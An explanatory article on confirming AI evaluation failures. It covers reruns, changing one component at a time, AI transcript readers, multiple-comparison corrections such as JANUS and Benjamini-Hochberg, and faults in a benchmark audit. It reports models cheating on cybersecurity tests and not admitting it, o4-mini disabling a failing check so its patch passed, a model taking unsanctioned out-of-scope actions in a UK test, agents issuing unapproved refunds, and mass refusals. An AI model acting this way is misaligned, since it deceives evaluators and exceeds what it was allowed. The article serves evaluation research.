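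Scoring the stored output again tests the scorer alone, because the model doesn't run. The shop can start by giving the judge the same transcript ten times. If the judge flags it only once, the verdict was partly luck, although it may still be right. A check by a different method is more informative. Here, someone can search the transcript for the refund and the approval, and compare it with the log of the test payment system. Suppose the judge had received only the last 50 messages and the manager's approval came earlier. The report is then a false alarm, and the investigation can stop. (For a formal verifier, the equivalent step is to run the network on the counterexample.)

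If the full record shows a £240 refund and no approval, the judge was right about what happened. The harness or the prompt could still have caused the unapproved refund.

### What reruns can show

The shop reruns the same request 20 times, and the agent asks for approval every time. It would be tempting to dismiss the first report as a glitch. But if the agent fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of 20 clean runs is (1 − p)^20. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

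p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

So the agent could still be failing on as many as 14% of runs. More reruns lower the limit, but slowly:

| Reruns, all clean | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Clean reruns therefore don't make the first report false, because the refund is still in the payment log. If the agent issues an unapproved refund once in 1,000 runs, 20 reruns will almost never reproduce the mistake, but a million similar requests would produce about 1,000 unapproved refunds.

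Real failures can be intermittent too. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran 122 tests of seven models on simulated corporate networks. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, investigators found unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, or about 8%. At that rate, someone who repeated a run 20 times would have an 18% chance of seeing no unsanctioned actions. The 8% is an average over all seven models, so the rate for some may have been much lower. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that its security team had detected unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, so the evidence for the incident didn't depend on a judge's opinion.

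A failure that recurs on every run is not a one-off accident, but it can still be an artifact of a permanent fault in the test. The coding test that requires two leading spaces will reject every patch that follows the task's instructions, however many times it is run.

The formula also assumes that the reruns are independent, which they aren't if the harness reuses stored replies or the same random seed. Anthropic reran its security incidents from a saved point just before each failure. This is an efficient way to study a rare failure, but the resulting rate applies only to runs that reach that point. Anthropic also warns that a model may misbehave in such reruns partly because it is continuing harmful behaviour already in the transcript.

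To tell a rare genuine failure from an artifact, the shop has to find out what was different about the failed run. If a tool timed out just before the refund, the shop can replay the conversation with and without the timeout. If the agent skips approval only after a timeout, the timeout is the trigger, and the shop should check whether the real tool ever times out. If the agent sometimes skips approval when nothing unusual happens, a rare genuine failure is the better explanation.

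Suppose the shop runs the request another 300 times, as it had planned to, and the agent skips approval in 9 of them. The failure rate is then 9 in 320 reruns, or 2.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.3% to 5.3%. The rate excludes the original run because the shop chose the request for having failed. At 2.8%, the first 20 reruns had a 57% chance of showing no failures.

### Changing one component at a time

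The shop now repeats the test with one change at a time. What it should conclude depends on which change makes the failure disappear:

| Change | What it means if the failure disappears |
|---|---|
| Scorer: the judge gets the whole transcript, including an earlier approval | The report was a false alarm. |
| Harness: the order page always shows the right price, where it had sometimes shown an old price of £95 | The failure was an artifact. The agent had reason to think the refund was under £100. |
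| Prompt: "should normally be approved" becomes "must always be approved" | The agent took advantage of a vague rule, or misread it. It didn't ignore a clear one. |
| Model: another model gets the same prompt and harness | The first model's behaviour is part of the cause. |

The second conclusion holds only if the fault is confined to the test. If the shop's real order page also shows old prices, customers will get unapproved refunds too, and the shop should fix the page before blaming the model. In the third case, the shop has to decide what it required. If managers meant "normally", some of the refunds may not have been failures.

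If only switching models makes the failure disappear, it is probably genuine. Another model's success isn't proof, because that model may just be better at working around a fault in the test, for example by checking a price twice. If every model fails, the task itself may be faulty, especially if stronger models fail more often. Kirgis and colleagues used this pattern to decide which airline tasks to examine first.

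Each change needs enough reruns to reveal a difference. With a failure rate of 2.8%, 20 reruns have a 57% chance of producing no failures, so a change that did nothing would often appear to work. Nine failures in 320 reruns before the change and none in 320 after it are much stronger evidence. If the change made no difference, the chance that all nine failures would fall in the first set is only about 1 in 500.

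The same change can have different effects depending on where in the transcript the researcher makes it. Anthropic inserted a reminder into the Mythos 5 transcript that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing the model read, the model stopped in 90% of reruns. When the reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped in 40%, and without the reminder it never stopped. A researcher who tried only the first position could have concluded that a clear instruction almost solves the problem.

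The matched control tests whether the judge reacts to the violation or to something that accompanies it. The shop could use an £80 refund, which needs no approval, and a £240 refund that a manager has approved. If the judge flags either one, it may be reacting to refunds or large amounts in general. If it flags neither, false alarms are less of a concern, but the judge could still miss a real violation.

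### Reading the transcript before the verdict

Raters who know that a tool has flagged a transcript tend to look for reasons to agree. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers from several evaluation organisations, therefore recommends hiding the tool's output and the researcher's expected result from human raters. OpenAI's engineers took a similar precaution in the SWE-Bench Pro audit.

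The shop can mix the flagged transcript with the controls and some unflagged runs, so that its readers don't assume everything they see is a failure. One careful reader is enough to establish whether an approval came before a refund, but a judgement such as whether a reply was rude needs several readers, because people will disagree. Even careful readers can miss a fault that leaves no trace in the transcript, such as an old price of £95, which looks normal to somebody who doesn't know the real price.

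Asking the agent is an unreliable way to confirm a failure. In UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), researchers asked models about their own attempts to cheat on cybersecurity tasks. The models didn't consistently admit to these attempts, and described them as wrong less than half the time. They also often left the cheating out of their reasoning, so reasoning that doesn't mention cheating is only weak evidence of good behaviour.

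If the failure survives all these steps, the shop can make a claim like this: "With our current prompt and order page, this version of the model refunded £240 without approval in 9 of 320 reruns of one request." The shop can't conclude that the agent breaks the rule in 3% of conversations, because it picked this request out of 400 for having failed. The evidence also doesn't show that the agent disregards spending limits in general.

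How much confirmation a claim needs also depends on what it is for. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that deletes databases. A few confirmed incidents are enough to raise a safety concern, and because such incidents are rare, false alarms are easy to weed out by hand. The search should therefore mainly avoid missing incidents. A claim that some behaviour causes an agent to fail needs an experiment, not just a correlation, and both missed cases and false alarms can bias the estimate.

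### How often scores and transcripts disagree

Evaluators have applied parts of this procedure to thousands of runs, mostly by analysing transcripts. In a 2025 case study, UK AISI examined 6,390 attempts by nine models at 71 cybersecurity tasks, in which an agent has to find hidden text called a flag. It found that about 30% of one model's transcripts were unusually long, at around 800 messages, and that 95% of the model's messages in those transcripts were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". The model usually entered these messages in the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

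The score counted these attempts as failures. The model didn't solve the tasks, and a developer who wanted a cooperative agent would call that a genuine failure. But the score couldn't show that the model lacked the skill, and UK AISI concluded that it couldn't tell whether the model could solve tasks it had never attempted. Three other models gave up less obviously. After an initial attempt, they declared the task impossible, asked the user for help or stopped using their tools. UK AISI didn't test whether better prompts would have raised any of the scores.

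CAISI, a centre within the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, looked for the opposite error, in which a run passes without solving the task as intended. It used language models to search its records and had people check every successful case of cheating that it reported. On Cybench, another set of cybersecurity tasks, GPT-5 had found the answer online in three cases and o3 in one. Among 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, o3 looked up a newer version of the code on two, and o4-mini passed five with changes that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the problem. In one of these five, the bug made a check in the program fail, and o4-mini disabled the check.

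These numbers are small, at most about 1% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, though CAISI warns that its search may have missed some cases. Attempts to cheat were much more common. Every model tried to guess a flag on at least one Cybench task, and none succeeded. Counting attempts would therefore greatly overestimate how much cheating inflated the scores. Kirgis and colleagues recommend first checking how often a behaviour occurs in passed and failed runs. If agents look for shortcuts almost only in runs that fail, the shortcuts can't have raised the score much.

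Disagreement is far more common on some other benchmarks. When Kirgis and colleagues removed the 25 faulty tasks from TAU-bench Airline, the average share of tasks that a model passed five times in a row rose from 20.8% to 40.0% across 13 models. Nine of the removed tasks had expected answers that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. They also cite two scoring faults on other benchmarks. One led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16% on a set of its own tasks, and the other lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on CORE-Bench by 17%.

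Automated tests and manual review can give different results because they apply different requirements. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes an experiment in which an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects. It passed the projects' tests on 38% of its attempts. METR reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to use. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. Most of these problems don't matter if the requirement is working code, but if the project must be able to accept the code, all four were genuine failures that the tests missed. Both projects are large and have strict standards, so the gap between passing the tests and being acceptable might be smaller elsewhere.

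Disagreement ranges from under 1% of tasks to half of them, so an analyst cannot apply a standard correction without reading transcripts from the benchmark being analyzed.

### Can anyone trust the readers?

A transcript may run to hundreds of messages, enough to support several explanations of why an agent failed. Anthropic's first account of its security incidents, which it later withdrew, was one such explanation. Language models make it possible to read more transcripts, but they make mistakes too. Kirgis and colleagues consider the objection that this doesn't remove the problem, because someone must then evaluate the model doing the reading, and that the money might be better spent on more runs. They reply that looking for a specific behaviour in a finished transcript is much easier than carrying out a long task, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still be a competent reader.

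Their own figures partly support this reply. They asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to decide whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault in failed runs on the airline benchmark. The models had to check whether the agent broke the written policy and whether it reasonably followed the customer's request. The models could blame the benchmark only if the agent passed both checks and they could identify a specific fault in the benchmark, such as an answer key that contradicted the policy.

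| Reader | Tasks flagged as faulty (of 50) | Also on Kirgis and colleagues' list of 25 | Also on Amazon's list of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 24 |

Both models found nearly all the faults that people had found, but about a third of GPT-5's flags and a quarter of Sonnet's were on tasks that Kirgis and colleagues considered sound. Their list isn't a fully independent standard, because they compiled it by checking an initial set of automated results. However, the models' results were much the same against a list from a team at Amazon, which had reviewed the benchmark separately. The two human lists disagree about 9 of the 50 tasks, so no reviewer could have matched both.

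AI readers can do much better when the question is narrower. Dubois and colleagues built one to classify whether an agent had refused a cybersecurity task. It chose the right one of four categories for 99% of 400 transcripts that a researcher had labelled. It is much easier to see whether an agent refused than whether a benchmark treated it unfairly. This suggests splitting a broad question such as "Why did the agent break the rule?" into parts that somebody can check, such as "Did it request approval before the refund?" and "What price had it seen?" The answers won't fully explain the agent's behaviour, but they leave less room for unsupported explanations. The shop can then test any explanation by changing the price or the rule.

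Dubois and colleagues also recommend making an AI reader cite the messages that support its verdict, because these readers sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript. Readers have also been known to start doing the agent's task instead of grading it. Running the reader again on the same transcripts shows how stable its verdicts are. Researchers who change the model behind the reader have to validate the reader again, because the new model may interpret the same instructions differently.

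CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that reviewing models often mistook legitimate solutions for cheating, because the cybersecurity tasks hide their flags in so many ways. The reviewing models became significantly more reliable when given the intended solution, and clearer rules in the agents' own prompts also reduced false alarms. According to *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), CAISI combined three reviewing models and reported only cases in which their average confidence was at least 5 out of 10. Averaging won't remove mistakes that all three share.

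Most of these safeguards reduce false alarms. To find missed failures, someone also has to read a sample of the transcripts the tool did not flag. Dubois and colleagues recommend this, but say it is still unclear how large a sample is enough.

Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests and found three incidents. It missed a fourth because the search had overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic discovered this incident only while collecting records for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, using a simple filter to select 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found all four known incidents and no others as severe. Finding the known incidents again is a good sign, but four is a small test, and this search can't find failures that don't involve the internet.

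## When failures seem to form a pattern, could it be chance?

After confirming some individual failures, a developer usually wants to know what they have in common. A pattern such as "it fails on long inputs" is more useful than a list of wrong answers because it suggests what to fix. But the pattern can be an artifact even if every failure is genuine, because somebody who tries enough explanations will find some that fit by chance.

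Suppose the developer checks 40 properties of the inputs, such as whether an input is long, contains a table or asks for a date. Each check uses the usual 5% significance level, so a property that has nothing to do with the errors still has a 5% chance of seeming to matter. If all 40 are irrelevant and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one apparent finding is

1 − 0.95^40 ≈ 87%.

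On average, two of the 40 properties will seem to matter. If the developer reports only those two, readers can't tell that the findings are probably flukes.

Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. Eight checks are enough for a 34% chance of a false finding, as Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) point out in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*. The problem also affects rankings of models. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) considers four equally good models, which make six pairs. Testing every pair at the 5% level would give a 26% chance of a false claim if the tests were independent. In the paper's simulation the chance was 19%, presumably because pairs that share a model tend to give related results.

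### How JANUS tests a pattern

In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) describe JANUS, a procedure for deciding which patterns to report. They tried it on Claude Haiku 4.5's answers to 160 questions written for the purpose. For each question, the model has to find a renewal code in a set of linked tables. In the easy version, one table links each project to its code. In the hard version, the model has to look up the project's vendor, then the vendor's subsidiary, then the subsidiary's code. The model got 58 questions wrong, sometimes by giving the vendor or the subsidiary instead of the code.

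JANUS looks for patterns in these errors as follows:

1. Fix the candidates before looking at the errors. Here there were ten yes/no properties. Five were basic: a long chain of lookups, an indirect question (which names a staff badge instead of a project), confusingly similar rows, needed rows near the ends of the tables, and flattened formatting. The other five were combinations of these.
2. Split the questions at random into a discovery set and a holdout set, here with 80 questions each.
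3. For each property, subtract the error rate on discovery questions without the property from the error rate on those with it.
4. Make decoys. To make one, JANUS takes a property and shuffles its yes and no labels among the discovery questions. The number of yeses stays the same and so do the errors, but any link between the two is now down to chance. The controlled audit used 200 decoys.
5. Compare the real differences with the decoys' differences, and choose a threshold that few decoys reach.
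6. Test the properties that reach the threshold on the holdout set. JANUS confirms a pattern only if the same group still has the higher error rate, by at least 10 percentage points, and both groups are large enough.

To choose the threshold, JANUS estimates what share of the selected properties would be there by chance. This is the estimated false discovery proportion:

(L/K) × D(τ) / max(1, R(τ))

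- τ is the threshold under consideration.
- L is the number of real properties, and K is the number of decoys.
- R(τ) is the number of real properties with a difference of at least τ in either direction.
- D(τ) is the number of decoys with a difference that large.

The share of decoys that pass is D(τ)/K, so multiplying it by L estimates how many real properties would pass by luck. Dividing by R(τ) gives this estimate as a share of the properties selected, and the "max" prevents division by zero. If 6 of the 10 real properties and 8 of the 200 decoys have a difference of at least 25 points, we would expect 8/200 × 10 = 0.4 real properties to pass by luck, which is 6.7% of the six that did. JANUS uses the lowest threshold at which this estimated share is 10% or less.

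The holdout set is necessary because picking the largest differences in the discovery set favours properties whose differences chance enlarged. That effect doesn't carry over to other questions, so a difference that was mostly due to chance will usually shrink in the holdout set.

### Six confirmed patterns and one main cause

JANUS confirmed six patterns in the controlled audit:

| Property | Error rate with it | Error rate without it | Difference in discovery set (points) | Difference in holdout set (points) |
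|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long chain | 65% | 7.5% | +67 | +48 |
| Long chain, indirect question | 72.5% | 24.2% | +55 | +42 |
| Long chain, indirect question, similar rows | 70% | 31.4% | +44 | +34 |
| Long chain, similar rows | 62.5% | 27.5% | +27 | +42 |
| Long chain, flattened formatting | 57.5% | 29.2% | +27 | +30 |
| Needed rows near the ends | 22.5% | 50% | −25 | −30 |

Five of the six involve a long chain, and Repantis and colleagues treat them as versions of one pattern. A developer who treated each row as a separate cause could waste a lot of time. Among long-chain questions, flattened formatting went with fewer errors, even though the row "Long chain, flattened formatting" suggests that it adds to the trouble. The published rates imply that the model got 23 of the 40 long-chain questions with flattened formatting wrong, compared with 29 of the 40 with ordinary formatting. The combination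 passed because the questions without it include all the easy ones.

The researchers had made the long chains difficult on purpose, so the audit shows that JANUS can recover a strong pattern that somebody already suspects. They also repeated the analysis with 200 other random splits of the same answers. The long-chain pattern passed every time, but the combination of three properties passed only 132 times. So whether JANUS reports one of the weaker patterns depends partly on which questions fall in each half.

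They then tried two public benchmarks. MuSiQue's questions require facts from several paragraphs, and LongBench v2 tests understanding of long texts. On samples from each, Haiku got 66 of 150 MuSiQue questions and 59 of 115 LongBench v2 questions wrong. The researchers tested 7 properties on MuSiQue and 41 on LongBench v2, and none got past the discovery set.

An earlier analysis of the same LongBench v2 answers shows what an auditor might have reported without these checks. For 20 of 34 properties, error rates differed by at least 10 points in the discovery set. The largest difference was for texts dense with named entities, where the error rate was 36 points lower. In the holdout set, that difference shrank to 5 points.

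### Do decoys work better than standard tests?

A permutation test is another way, besides decoys, to find out how large a difference chance can produce. It calculates the difference for every way of reassigning a property's yes and no labels among the questions. The p-value is the share of these reassignments that give a difference at least as large as the observed one.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure then corrects for the number of properties, L. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank r with a cutoff of q × r/L, where q is the share of false findings the auditor will accept. It finds the last p-value that is below its cutoff, then selects that property and every property with a smaller p-value. With 40 properties and q = 10%, the cutoffs are 0.0025 for the smallest p-value, 0.005 for the next, and so on. If the p-values are valid and don't depend on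 one another in certain ways, false findings will make up at most 10% of the selected properties, averaged over many audits, a guarantee that JANUS doesn't offer.

The named-entity pattern had a p-value of 0.008, which would pass an ordinary test at the 5% level. But it was the smallest of 34 p-values, so its Benjamini-Hochberg cutoff at q = 10% was 0.003, and the pattern was not significant after the correction.

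On the controlled audit, Benjamini-Hochberg at q = 10% selected the same six patterns as JANUS, and all six passed the holdout check. At q = 5%, it selected two. Testing each property separately at the 5% level, without correction, selected four. The correction at q = 10% can select more than uncorrected testing because, when six of ten properties pass, the cutoff for the sixth is 0.06, which is looser than 0.05. None of the methods selected anything on the public benchmarks. Repantis and colleagues acknowledge that decoys had no advantage over permutation tests here.

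JANUS did worse when there was nothing to find. The researchers kept each audit's properties but shuffled the errors among the questions, so that any remaining pattern was a fluke. They did this 50,000 times for each audit, and counted how often each method confirmed at least one pattern after the holdout check:

| Audit | JANUS | Benjamini-Hochberg (q = 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled | 3.3% | 1.4% |
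| MuSiQue | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 8.5% | 1.4% |

The high rate for LongBench v2 comes largely from using only 100 decoys for 41 properties. If one property and one decoy reach the threshold, the estimated false discovery proportion is 41%, which is far too high to pass. A lone property can therefore pass only if its difference is larger than those of all 100 decoys. If no differences were real and all 141 were independent, the largest would belong to a property rather than a decoy 41 times out of 141, or 29% of the time. In the simulations, where the properties overlap, at least one property passed the discovery stage 23% of the time.

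Using 1,000 decoys reduced the rate of false confirmations from 8.4% to 3.7% in a separate set of simulations. Decoys need no new answers from the model, so an auditor who uses JANUS has little reason to make only 100. But for simple yes/no properties like these, an auditor can also use the standard test, which produced fewer false patterns.

Any correction depends on which tests the auditor counts. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a study of a benchmark for sycophancy, applies Holm's correction to three groupings of its tests. One result, about whether an effect of position differs between models, is significant when the correction covers only the main hypotheses but not when it covers every comparison in the paper. The paper adopts the narrower grouping because it matches its claims. That is defensible, but an auditor who chooses a grouping after seeing the results can choose one that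 keeps a favourite finding significant, so it helps that the paper reports all three. The software library *evalci* (2026) removes some of this freedom by correcting for every comparison between models that it runs, including those the user might not report.

### How large does a pattern have to be?

The stricter a check is about flukes, the more real patterns it misses. Statistical power is the chance that a test detects an effect that really exists. Repantis and colleagues measured it by simulating audits with the same numbers of questions, properties and decoys as their own. In each simulation, one property raised the error rate from 40% to some higher value, and the others did nothing. This table gives the share of simulations in which JANUS confirmed the real pattern:

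| Audit size | 5 points | 10 points | 15 points | Difference needed for about 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | 0.9% | 3.3% | 8.7% | 36–37 points |
| MuSiQue | 1.0% | 3.7% | 9.7% | 36–37 points |
| LongBench v2 | 0.4% | 1.5% | 3.8% | 46–47 points |

Most developers would want to know if a model got 55% of one kind of question wrong and 40% of the rest. In simulated audits the size of the LongBench v2 one, JANUS confirmed a real 15-point difference like this only 3.8% of the time, but confirmed a false pattern 8.5% of the time when no real one existed. The two figures come from different simulations, but they suggest that even a confirmed pattern would have been weak evidence of a moderate difference.

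More questions would help, up to a point. The researchers give an approximate formula for the size of the holdout set. For an 80% chance of passing the holdout check, a 15-point difference needs about 280 holdout questions, if half of them have the property and the error rate on the rest is 40%. The audits had between 60 and 80. A 12-point difference needs about 1,700, because the required number grows with the inverse square of the gap between the true difference and the 10-point minimum. If the true difference is below 10 points, extra questions eventually make confirmation less likely, since the measured difference settles below the minimum. An auditor therefore has to decide what size of difference matters before deciding how many questions to ask. (*evalci* can do a similar calculation for comparisons between two models.)

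"No confirmed pattern" means that none of the listed properties showed a large enough difference in this sample to pass the checks. The errors may still follow a pattern that is too weak to detect in this sample, or one that nobody put on the list. The researchers excluded one property, whether the first and last supporting paragraphs were next to each other, because this was true of only nine of the 150 MuSiQue questions. The LongBench v2 sample contained only texts that the benchmark labels "short", because the researchers had limited the length, so their result can't rule out that the model fails on long inputs.

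### Tools that search for patterns

An auditor may not think of the right candidates, so slice-finding tools search a dataset for groups, or slices, on which a model does badly. SliceLine (Sagadeeva and Boehm, 2021) searches combinations of properties and gives each slice a score that rises with its error rate and its size. The user can set how much weight each gets.

Repantis and colleagues ran SliceLine on the answers from their three audits. On the controlled questions, it found slices with error rates of 88% and 95%, both involving long chains. On MuSiQue, it found slices with error rates of 55% to 57%, compared with 44% overall. On LongBench v2, it found slices with error rates of 85% to 93%, compared with 51% overall. The 93% slice combined shorter texts, questions that shared much of their wording with the text, and few named entities.

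SliceLine searches so many slices that a 93% error rate in one of them can arise by chance. With 41 yes/no properties, there are 85,280 ways to combine three of them, counting each as present or absent. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of getting each question wrong, whatever the question's properties, and each combination covers 14 questions. The chance that the model gets at least 13 of the 14 (93%) wrong in a given slice is only about 0.09%, but we would still expect about 78 such slices among the 85,280.

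Sagadeeva and Boehm considered this problem but chose not to build in a correction. They argued that false discoveries are unlikely because SliceLine shows only the top few slices, people inspect them, and each slice must have a minimum size, by default at least 32 examples. The minimum size helps a great deal. If each combination in the same example covered 32 questions, a search would find a slice with 30 or more wrong only about once in 100 tries. But the comparison with JANUS must have used a lower minimum. The 95% slice consists of long-chain questions with ordinary formatting, and the model got only 29 of those wrong, so the slice can't contain more than 30 questions. A minimum of 32 would also do little to show that a modest difference, like the one on MuSiQue, is real.

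Slice Finder, the earlier tool by Chung and colleagues, corrects for multiple comparisons while it searches. It starts with an allowance for false findings, uses some of it on each test, and adds to it whenever a test finds a significant result. This suits a search because, unlike Benjamini-Hochberg, the method doesn't require the number of tests in advance.

Even if a slice isn't a fluke, a person can describe it incorrectly. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*. Suppose a model correctly classifies 90% of photos of zebras with people. An error-finding tool may return only the other 10%, and someone looking at those photos will conclude that the model always fails on zebras with people.

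Plumb and colleagues also tested four slice-finding tools on models with planted weaknesses. On simple synthetic images, the tools found 43% to 88% of the planted weaknesses, and only 2% to 9% of the slices they returned were false (not counting models on which a tool found nothing). On real photographs, the tools found 9% to 48% of the planted weaknesses, but the researchers couldn't calculate a rate of false slices because a model trained on real photographs may also have weaknesses that nobody planted.

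In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) asked 15 students with machine learning experience to explain slices in words, such as "broccoli on pizza". They then tested each explanation on a separate sample of photos that matched it, and counted it as correct if the model's accuracy was at least 20 points lower than for that object in general. Of the 136 explanations they could test, 51% were correct. The rate was 73% for slices from a tool called Domino, 49% for slices from another tool, PlaneSpot, and 35% when the slice was a random set of errors. An explanation that fitted most of the photos in a slice was no more likely to be correct than one that fitted fewer. For three-quarters of the slices from the two tools, at least one of the three students who saw the slice gave a different explanation from the others.

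Language models can now propose far more explanations than anyone could check by hand. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) use a language model to describe how a model's behaviour changes after developers modify it. For each topic, the language model reads pairs of responses from the original and modified models and proposes one difference. Another language model then uses that description to judge which of the two models wrote each new response. The researchers apply Benjamini-Hochberg to the results, so a proposal passes only if it helps identify which model wrote a response more often than chance would explain.

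Out of 135 proposals for each modified model, an average of 108 passed for a model trained on another model's reasoning, and 41 for a model in which the researchers had edited ten facts. None passed for a model trained to forget Harry Potter. This contrast is good evidence that the pipeline doesn't simply approve everything the language model suggests. But a proposal often combines several differences, and it can pass even if only some of them are real. The zero result also came only from prompts about values and personality. With prompts asking for facts about particular people and things, an average of 10 out of 50 proposals passed for the Harry Potter model, which had become slightly more likely to give vague, incomplete or incorrect answers.

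## Can the check on the analysis be wrong too?

Holdout sets, blind readers and benchmark audits are meant to catch artifacts, but each can produce its own. An audit of a test is itself a measurement that relies on code to change the inputs, score the outputs and turn the scores into a claim. A mistake in any of that code can make the claim wrong.

These mistakes are hard to see from outside. Developers can use an audit to check a benchmark score they doubt, but they usually have only the audit's published numbers to judge it by, and a broken audit can produce plausible numbers. If an audit reports that rewording the questions never changed a model's score, the benchmark may be robust, or the model may never have received the reworded questions.

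Li and colleagues ran into this problem in *Auditing the Audit*, the July 2026 paper whose original script marked unreadable TruthfulQA answers as wrong. They wanted to test whether five safety benchmarks measure what they are supposed to. The benchmarks were TruthfulQA, CrowS-Pairs, BBQ (social bias), ToxiGen (recognising toxic statements) and XSTest (refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous). They ran 200 questions from each on two open models of about the same size, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct.

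They edited every question in several ways. Format edits changed things like the labels on the options, wording edits paraphrased the question, and content edits changed what it tested, for example by making a toxic statement harmless. Scores on a good benchmark should react mainly to the content edits, so the audit calculated this ratio for each model and benchmark:

(average change from content edits) / (average change from format or wording edits, whichever is larger)

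The denominator can't go below 0.01, which prevents division by zero. A ratio above 1 counts in the benchmark's favour.

### Five faults in one audit

Some of the edits had no effect because they never reached the scorer. Li and colleagues had fixed the code that displayed the questions, but the scorer built its prompts with separate code that they hadn't updated. Only 0.2% of the format edits to TruthfulQA appeared to leave the prompt unchanged when checked with the display code, but 100% of them left the scorer's prompts unchanged. The audit would have wrongly shown that the model was highly robust to formatting changes.

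The pattern-matching script also made the model seem more sensitive to formatting than it was. Format edits changed how the model phrased its answers, which changed how many of them the script could parse.

The audit also departed from the benchmarks' own scoring rules. Besides the reversed answer key for CrowS-Pairs, it used a version of TruthfulQA in which the software lists the right answers first, so any preference for early options raises the score. Qwen got a perfect 1.000 on one run. Li and colleagues switched to a version with one right answer and shuffled the options.

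The fourth fault was in the error bars. The audit estimated uncertainty by redrawing the questions at random many times, but it drew the original and edited scores separately, so it didn't compare each question with its own edited version. If a model gets half of 200 questions right and an edit changes nothing, the difference should be zero in every draw, but drawing the scores separately makes it vary by about 10 percentage points either way. Li and colleagues have less evidence for this fault than for the others, because their example comes from a third model that they later dropped, and they have no matching result from the repaired code.

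The last fault was the choice of metric. BBQ's content edits swap one social group for another, which shouldn't change a fair model's answer, so the ratio penalises BBQ for working as designed. Qwen's score didn't change under these edits, which could mean that the benchmark is broken or that the model is fair. It could also mean neither, since Qwen got only 34% right on three-option questions, about the same as guessing.

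### A repair that broke something else

While fixing the edits that never reached the scorer, Li and colleagues introduced a new bug. The ToxiGen scorer was supposed to compare the model's probabilities for two possible first tokens of its answer, one for "toxic" and one for "non-toxic". But the code retrieved probabilities for only the 50 most likely tokens. On most questions neither answer's token was among them, so the scorer gave both a probability of zero and defaulted to the more common class in the data.

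The scorer now gave the same answer almost regardless of what the model did. Format and wording edits changed the score by zero. Content edits changed it by 0.2, but only because they changed which answer was right. The audit's formula gives a ratio of 0.2/0.01 = 20, which looks like a very good result. After the repair, the ToxiGen ratios were 8.2 for Qwen and 11.2 for Mistral.

The researchers found the bug only when they looked at the underlying probabilities after a rerun, by which time they already had publishable numbers. They changed the code to request the two tokens directly and wrote a test that fails if the bug returns. Over the whole project, repairs changed the verdict for seven of the ten combinations of model and benchmark.

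Li and colleagues therefore ask auditors to publish a log of every fault they find, including the wrong number it produced, how someone noticed it, and how much fixing it changed the result. The log would help readers judge how carefully the auditors looked, although it can't include the faults they missed.

### The six-point gate

They also propose six conditions that a result must meet before anyone treats it as confirmed:

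1. Fewer than 20% of the edits leave the scorer's prompt unchanged, and a pattern-matching scorer can read at least 95% of the answers.
2. The model does clearly better than guessing on the original questions.
3. Format or wording edits change the score by at least 0.02, so that a tiny denominator doesn't inflate the ratio.
4. The error bars compare each question with its own edited version.
5. The audit states whether a content edit is supposed to change the model's answer.
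6. Every repair to the scoring comes with an inspection of the scorer's output and a test for the bug.

The ten combinations came out as follows:

| Outcome | Number | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible: edits don't reach the scorer | 2 | CrowS-Pairs with both models |
| Ineligible: ratio doesn't suit the benchmark | 1 | BBQ with Mistral |
| Nobody has validated the scorer | 3 | ToxiGen with both models, XSTest with Qwen |
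| Failed condition 2, 3 or 4 | 2 | BBQ with Qwen, XSTest with Mistral |
| Exploratory | 2 | TruthfulQA with both models |
| Confirmatory | 0 | |

No result could have been confirmatory, because Li and colleagues had proposed the last two conditions but not yet implemented them. The count of zero follows from their rules, so it isn't evidence for or against the benchmarks' validity.

The gate did block some misleading numbers, including the highest ratio in the study, 84.9. That ratio was for Mistral on XSTest, where format and wording edits barely changed the score and the model didn't do clearly better than guessing.

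Even the two exploratory results deserve suspicion. On TruthfulQA, the average change from content edits was 1.000 for both models. Each answer scores 0 or 1, so every edit must have turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. A real reaction to the questions is unlikely to be so regular. If the edits simply reversed which answers counted as right, a model that ignored them would produce this pattern. Li and colleagues don't discuss this figure, but they warn that a high ratio can come from an undetected scoring fault.

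### An audit that hid its own findings

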